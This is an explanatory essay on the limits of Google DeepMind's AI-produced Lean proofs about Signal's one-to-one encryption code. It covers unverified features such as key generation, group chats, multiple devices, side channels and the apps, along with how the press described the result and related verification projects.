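Clive Robinson, the reader of Schneier's blog who asked who would read it all, estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines on 350 pages. By that measure, the proofs DeepMind's agents wrote would fill 650 paperbacks, and the trusted part would fill fewer than three, or about 900 pages. Lean definitions are much slower to read than a novel, but a few specialists could read them in weeks.

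Robinson's complaint has an older and deeper version. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked the whole idea of program verification. They held that people come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which mathematicians read the proof, criticise it and use it elsewhere, and that a long formal proof nobody wants to read never goes through that process. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton renew the argument against OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in October. They call the release "industrial pollution" and predict that people, whose attention is finite, will be unable to separate signal from noise fast enough.

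Their new paper is about mathematics, where understanding why a theorem holds is much of the point. Someone who sends messages through libsignal needs to know only that the theorem is true, and the kernel can check that without a human reader. But if a new release of libsignal breaks an unreadable proof, there may be nobody who knows the argument well enough to repair it, and the maintainers will depend on agents to find another.

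The argument is much stronger against the 26,000 lines. DeMillo and Lipton list specification among the three failings of automated proof. The definitions in DeepMind's release need the kind of attention the two describe, from outsiders who read them, dispute them and try to use them for something else.

A proof from another field shows how quickly outsiders can deal with the rest. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that by the next day the Lean community had certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed four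 questions to ask about such code, and their checks answered all of them. Does the statement in Lean mean the same as the one mathematicians write in ordinary language? Does the code compile? Is the theorem it proves the one its author advertised? And does the proof depend on a kernel bug?

The last three questions are as easy to ask about DeepMind's files, which are well under half as long. The first is far harder. The Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, and those lines were already in a shared library when Alpöge's proof arrived. Stating the security of a Signal conversation takes some 18,000 lines, which a single team wrote for this project. Nobody could compare those lines in a day with what Signal's users expect.

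The third question matters too. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post in which Buzzard set out the questions, warns that AI-written Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it. According to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI papers with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only one of its corollaries, though OpenAI had never promised more than that. Anyone examining DeepMind's release would likewise have to find the ten theorems in the files and compare each one with the property that the announcement and the press say it establishes.

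### Checks from outside Google

DeepMind has published the Lean files, so anyone with enough computing power can check them with Lean's kernel. All nine people who wrote the paper work at Google or Google DeepMind. Some of them know the field well enough to criticize such a specification severely, but they are not independent of this one.

Signal's own staff come closest to outside reviewers. *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (SmartHome Kompass, 2026), from a German consumer site that produces its news items with AI tools, reports that they gave feedback on the method. Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, told the press that the verification had increased his confidence in the privacy protections of Signal's code. His opinion carries weight because he co-wrote the specification of the handshake and would quickly notice a wrong formula for SK. But the staff could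 have commented on the method without reading all 26,000 lines, and Signal has every reason to welcome good news about its product.

On the day of the release, SmartHome Kompass found no independent confirmation and noted that DeepMind was the only source, which was to be expected so soon. Later press accounts don't mention anyone outside the project who has rebuilt the proofs, run them through a second kernel or reviewed the definitions, though someone may have done so without announcing it. Rebuilding the proofs would be the simpler task, and the Riemann proof suggests that size alone would not prevent it.

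The review could come from Signal Shot, which Lean FRO describes as a joint effort with the Beneficial AI Foundation and Signal. Its members have to write their own Lean definitions of the same handshake and ratchets, and of an attacker. They have some ties to DeepMind's team, as Chaudhuri and Kohli sit on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science that Signal Shot uses, with Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. Still, two teams that formalise one protocol separately are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. If DeepMind's definitions forbade a theft that Signal Shot's allowed, comparing them would reveal the difference, and the teams would have to work out whether Signal's design requires the restriction or somebody made an error.

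## The code, features and attacks outside the proof

Most of Signal would remain unverified even if the definitions were flawless. DeepMind's theorems cover about 560 kilobytes of compiled code, enough for two people to set up a session and exchange messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues left out other code that Signal's users rely on to make keys, run group chats, link a laptop to a phone and show messages on a screen. They name some of this as future work, but no plans for the rest appear in the press accounts.

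### Key generation

Every private key in the protocol starts as random bytes. To make an elliptic-curve key, a program gets 32 of them from the operating system, sets a few bits to the values the standard requires, and computes the public key from the result. Alice's phone does this when she registers, whenever it sends new prekeys to the server, and throughout a conversation, because the ratchets keep using new key pairs.

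This code is harder to specify than the rest because a single run cannot show that a key was predictable. A perfect generator produces every string with equal probability, including 32 zeros. By contrast, a single run can show that a decryption routine returned the wrong message. A proof about libsignal could establish that the program never weakens or reuses the bytes it receives, but it could not establish that those bytes were unpredictable, because that depends on the hardware and the operating system.

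*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists key generation as out of scope, and none of the press accounts includes it in DeepMind's future work. A mistake in key generation can go unnoticed for years. In 2006 a developer of Debian, a version of Linux, removed some code from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library. For almost two years, each new key of a given size on a given type of computer depended only on a process number below 32,768. The keys looked random and the programs that used them worked, but anyone could have listed every possible key.

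### First contact

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob have each other's identity keys before they start. In practice, Alice's phone gets Bob's key from Signal's server. Hess (2026), in *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats*, points out that a compromised server could return a false key, and her phone would then encrypt her messages to the attacker. Every theorem could still be true, because Alice's conversation with the attacker would be secure.

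Until this year, users could catch such a swap only by comparing key fingerprints, which Signal calls safety numbers. Signal has now added Automatic Key Verification, a form of "key transparency". In such systems, the server commits to every user's key in a log, and auditors check that the log stays consistent, so the server can't secretly show Alice one key for Bob and everyone else another. Trail of Bits, the security company that published Hess's post, wrote an auditing program from scratch and runs it as one of three auditors.

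Antipov notes that DeepMind did not assess this function in the finished app. Users need it as well as the proofs, because the theorems describe Alice's protection only if she has Bob's real key, and the log makes that more likely.

### Group messages, hidden senders and servers

Signal has a method for group messages called sender keys. Alice's phone makes a chain key for the group and sends it to the other members through their one-to-one sessions. After that, it encrypts each group message once, and the server passes copies to everyone. Without sender keys, her phone could encrypt each message to a group of 50 people 49 times, once for each one-to-one session.

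DeepMind's theorems cover sessions like the ones that carry this chain key, but not the group messages. Group messages also have weaker protection, because Bob's replies add no fresh secret to Alice's chain. The chain can still provide forward secrecy because it moves forward with each message. But a thief who copies her chain key can decrypt her later group messages until her phone replaces it, for example after somebody leaves the group. Repeating the two-person proof 49 times would therefore not prove post-compromise security for the group.

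A theorem about group conversations would also need to define membership, which isn't necessary for a conversation between two people. If a program kept using an old key after removing someone from the group, that person might still be able to read new messages.

The paper lists group chats, sealed sender and server-side protocols as future work and gives no timetable for any of them, according to *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票* (2026), the Chinese edition of *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*.

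Sealed sender encrypts the sender's identity along with the message, so the server learns where to deliver it but not who sent it. A bug in this feature could reveal who wrote to whom while leaving the text unreadable. DeepMind's theorems assume the attacker controls the servers, so the secrecy of the text doesn't depend on their honesty, but none of the reported theorems limits what a server can learn about who is talking to whom.

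The subpoena in that article's title gives some idea of what Signal's own servers keep. In October 2026, federal prosecutors in Washington asked Signal about four phone numbers. Three had no Signal account, and for the fourth, Signal handed over the date and time the account was created and the date it last connected. This is good evidence of Signal's current practice, but its operators could start keeping more data without changing the verified code.

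### Several devices

If Alice uses a phone and a laptop, and Bob uses a phone, a laptop and a tablet, their five devices form ten pairs. Said and Morio explain that each pair typically maintains its own one or more sessions, and that a component called Sesame creates, deletes and selects these sessions. DeepMind's machine-code theorems apply only when each person has one device. The press accounts describe use across several devices as out of scope and don't list it as future work.

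Extra devices weaken forward secrecy in a way the two-phone example doesn't show. Bob's phone may receive message A1 and delete its key within a second, but if his laptop has been off for a month, it still holds the secrets it needs to decrypt its own copy of A1. A thief who recorded that copy in transit and takes those secrets from the laptop can read the message.

Recovery after a theft is harder still, because a conversation can involve more than one session. According to Said and Morio, Sesame's rules for handling decryption errors and out-of-sync sessions prevent some stronger forms of post-compromise security. Their models of Signal and WhatsApp both reproduce a known counterexample. Broadly, one session may have recovered while Mallory can still use stolen keys in another session that Bob's phone accepts.

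This doesn't contradict DeepMind's theorem if the theorem concerns a single session, as its condition about "the next key update" suggests. But Alice and Bob care about the whole conversation, and two people can have several sessions even with one phone each. This exclusion comes closest to limiting a property that DeepMind did prove.

In another known attack, which Antipov mentions, an intruder links their own device to a victim's account without breaking any cryptography, usually by tricking the victim into approving the link. The victim's contacts then encrypt their messages correctly for the intruder as well. No theorem about encryption can prevent this, because the program is doing what the account owner apparently asked for.

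### Side channels and leftover secrets

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. For example, a routine that compares two secret values one byte at a time might stop at the first difference. It then runs slightly longer when more of the leading bytes match, and someone who can measure the time precisely may be able to find the secret byte by byte. Constant-time code is meant to prevent this.

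If DeepMind's description of the processor doesn't include time or electricity, the theorems apply equally to any two programs that compute the same results, even if one leaks a key through its timing. Press accounts report that side channels such as this are out of scope and don't mention future work on them.

Researchers can extend a model of this kind to cover many timing leaks. They add a record of what an observer might learn from each instruction, usually which way each jump went and which memory addresses the program used, and then prove that the record is the same whatever the secrets are. It is useful to do this for compiled code, because a compiler can turn careful source code into instructions whose timing depends on a secret. Power use is much harder to model because it varies from chip to chip, but an attacker generally has to get close to the phone to measure it.

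DeepMind's secrecy theorems do not rule out leaks through network timing. In September, the site that published *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reported in a headline that WhatsApp and Signal leak users' daily routines to anyone with their number. The article is about delivery receipts, the automatic confirmations that a message has arrived. Such a leak would reveal nothing about the text of the messages.

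The project also leaves out secrets that remain elsewhere in memory, so the forward secrecy theorem doesn't cover a thief who copies all of the phone's memory and finds an old key in a temporary buffer.

### The Android and iOS apps

Signal's apps store messages in a database, show notifications, handle photos, link new devices and call libsignal for cryptography. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the researchers did not verify the apps directly and expect the results to apply to the apps only if they run the protocol code unchanged. The press accounts don't list verifying the apps as future work.

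Signal publishes the source code of its apps, so an outsider can check part of this condition by looking up which version of libsignal a release contains. If the version isn't 0.105.4, they would have to compare its protocol code with that of 0.105.4.

However, an app can undermine libsignal's guarantees by using even unchanged code badly. Suppose Alice's phone crashes and the app restores yesterday's copy of her session with Bob. Her next message could then use a key that already encrypted an earlier message. So the expectation is reasonable only if the app also saves every new state, never goes back to an old one, and gives libsignal the right identity key for each contact. The layer that translates the app's Java or Swift calls for the Rust library must also pass everything on correctly. The press accounts do not report that DeepMind checked any of this.

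Once an app has decrypted a message, the operating system can access it. *Signal 對作業系統 AI 助理的截圖封鎖與限制* (2026) summarises a warning that Signal published on 20 November about the AI assistants in Apple's and Google's operating systems. An assistant that reads the screen gets the same text as the user and may store it in a database or send it to a remote server, where Signal has no control over it.

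Signal's iPhone app now blocks screenshots by default under iOS 27. The Android app turns on a similar block when it detects an assistant requesting access to the screen. On the Mac, Signal found no reliable way to block screenshots and advises users to exclude the app in Siri's settings. Signal calls the remedy incomplete, and a user's settings don't protect messages that the recipient reads on an unprotected Mac.

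End-to-end encryption is useful despite weaknesses of this sort. Without it, whoever controls the server can read everyone's messages at once. Encryption forces an attacker to get into individual devices, which takes more work and carries more risk of discovery. A reader of Schneier's blog therefore went too far in writing, "If you don't have end-point security, you've got worse than nothing." Clive Robinson agreed with the reader that a strong link in a weak chain can do harm, and he may be right about people who trust the encryption so much that they neglect their phones.

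### Functions the press accounts do not mention

The press accounts of DeepMind's work do not mention several other functions of Signal, either as covered or as excluded:

- voice and video calls, which the phones set up through encrypted messages but encrypt with separate code
- encrypted backups
- contact discovery, which finds out who in a phone's address book uses Signal
- attachments such as photos, which the app encrypts with their own keys and uploads separately
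- profile names and pictures
- usernames
- disappearing messages, which each device has to delete on time

Signal's page on government requests lists messages, calls, contacts, groups, profile names and avatars as end-to-end encrypted. Of these, the reported theorems cover only messages between two people. Contact discovery and backups depend partly on Signal's servers, so they may be meant to count as server-side protocols, but the accounts do not define that term.

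A confidentiality theorem for messages would only partly cover attachments. When Alice sends Bob a photo, the key to the file travels in an ordinary message, so the theorem would cover the key. It would not show that the app encrypted the photo properly before uploading it.

### WhatsApp and Google Messages

According to *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票*, the paper mentions that WhatsApp, Meta's Messenger and Google Messages use variants of the Signal protocol. The theorems depend on the instructions in one libsignal binary, and those apps run different instructions. If Meta removed a signature check from WhatsApp, the theorems would all still be true.

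The half of the argument that concerns only the protocol might still be reusable, since it would apply to any program that follows the same rules. For WhatsApp, someone would first have to establish which rules it follows. Said and Morio found previously undocumented differences between libsignal and WhatsApp's modified copy of it, including in the Double Ratchet. These differences aren't necessarily weaknesses, but a proof about one version may not hold for the other.

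This is harder for WhatsApp because its code is not public. In *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp*, Albrecht, Dowling and Jones (2025) used limited documentation and reverse engineering to work out how WhatsApp handles group messaging across several devices, then proved security guarantees for it. DeepMind's proofs leave out this kind of messaging even for Signal. However, the paper's theorems apply to a description of WhatsApp, and the paper does not prove that the app's code matches that description.

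Google would find it easier to examine Google Messages, since it owns the code and employs the team that built AlphaProof Code. None of the press accounts reports that the team has examined that app or plans to.

### How the press described the result

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* cites an article from the Apple news site 9to5Mac headlined "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". That headline is wrong about WhatsApp and omits every condition on the Signal result, including the assumptions about cryptographic primitives and the restriction to two people with one device each.

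WhatsApp may have ended up in the headline because of a WIRED passage that Schneier quoted, which described the work as "further independent validation" of the cryptography that protects communications on Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp. That description is defensible if "cryptography" means the design the apps share, although Google is hardly independent when it comes to Google Messages. But a reader could easily take "cryptography" to mean the encryption code in all three apps.

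Other outlets were more careful. Ars Technica republished WIRED's report under the headline "Google DeepMind just mathematically verified key parts of Signal", in which "key parts" limits the claim. *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) named the protocol, although the new part of the work was connecting the protocol to compiled code. Antipov's Russian headline reported that Signal's encryption had passed Google's mathematical check and added that questions about security remained. EconoTimes had the most accurate headline, which said DeepMind had verified "a Compiled Signal Harness", but probably few people outside the field would know what that meant.

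DeepMind is partly responsible for the confusion. Kohli and Chaudhuri titled their announcement *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, which leaves out both the harness and the limit to one-to-one chats. The paper explains its exclusions in detail, but many more people will read the announcement's title.

### Kret on confidence and Chaudhuri on scale

Ehren Kret of Signal said the work "gives us even greater confidence" in the code's privacy guarantees. Signal already had proofs about its design and some of its source code, which fits the phrase "even greater". Kret did not claim that anyone had proved the app secure.

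Swarat Chaudhuri, the paper's first author, told WIRED that there is "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software. The abstract contains a more optimistic suggestion that AI can make formal verification practical for real-world systems. The two statements are compatible if those systems are small, critical components like the one in this project.

The agents wrote 6.5 million lines of proof for 140,000 instructions, or about 46 lines per instruction. At that rate, a program 100 times as large would need 650 million lines. Antipov reports that DeepMind has not disclosed what the experiment cost. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge which other programs would be worth the expense.

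The main obstacle to verifying a whole messaging app may be agreeing on what some of its features should do, rather than cost. Cryptographers had spent years working out what forward secrecy means before DeepMind's team wrote the definition in Lean. There is no comparable definition of a notification that reveals too much, or of a screen that makes it clear enough that Bob's identity key has changed. People would have to agree on such definitions before agents could prove that the code meets them.

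### Other work on the gaps

Two other projects address parts of Signal that DeepMind's theorems don't. One is Signal Shot, an effort to verify Signal's Rust source in Lean. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced it as a community challenge at a workshop in Paris in April 2026, less than seven months before DeepMind published its proofs.

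Signal Shot's first models cover the same handshake and ratchets that DeepMind verified, so finishing them would not extend the proofs to group chats or calls. It would help with the phone apps, since a proof about source code isn't limited to one build. Slides from the Beneficial AI Foundation link to a map of the functions in curve25519-dalek, the elliptic-curve library, showing how they depend on one another and which have proofs. Contributors coordinate the remaining work through a public task list on GitHub.

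Proofs of this kind break down into thousands of small statements, for instance that a position lies within an array. In slides prepared before the launch, Lean's developers describe tools that prove many such statements automatically, and say that verifying something as large as Signal would be "slow and painful" without them. Neither the foundation's slides nor Lean FRO's slides of 4 June 2026 report a finished proof of the whole protocol.

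The other project, Said and Morio's *From Specs to Apps* of September 2026, studies apps as they run, including WhatsApp. The team monitored an April 2026 test version of Signal Desktop and a November 2025 version of WhatsApp Web. It also built a formal model of each app's protocol, the first for WhatsApp Web, and used the verification tool Tamarin to prove authentication and the secrecy of the first root key in both models.

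The Signal analysis includes an attacker who can break Diffie–Hellman, as a quantum computer would. The authentication result doesn't hold if the attacker breaks Diffie–Hellman before Bob completes the handshake, a limit noted in Signal's specification. The model also includes sealed sender. The team checked that the app's use of it matched the model but did not separately prove that it hides the sender.

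These results are broader than DeepMind's but less conclusive, because the monitor links Tamarin's proofs only to the runs it observed. It detected security faults that the team inserted on purpose, a test much like DeepMind's with the two old bugs. But it cannot detect side channels, memory leaks or faulty storage, so it would miss an app that kept an old copy of a session. The team also did not examine the phone apps, only a desktop program and a website.

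Modelling and monitoring WhatsApp Web took three person-weeks, compared with up to 20 for DeepMind's proofs. Said and Morio have published their models and materials and propose that developers run the monitor each time they change their code. Running it permanently in a released app would first require automating the instrumentation, which is still done by hand.
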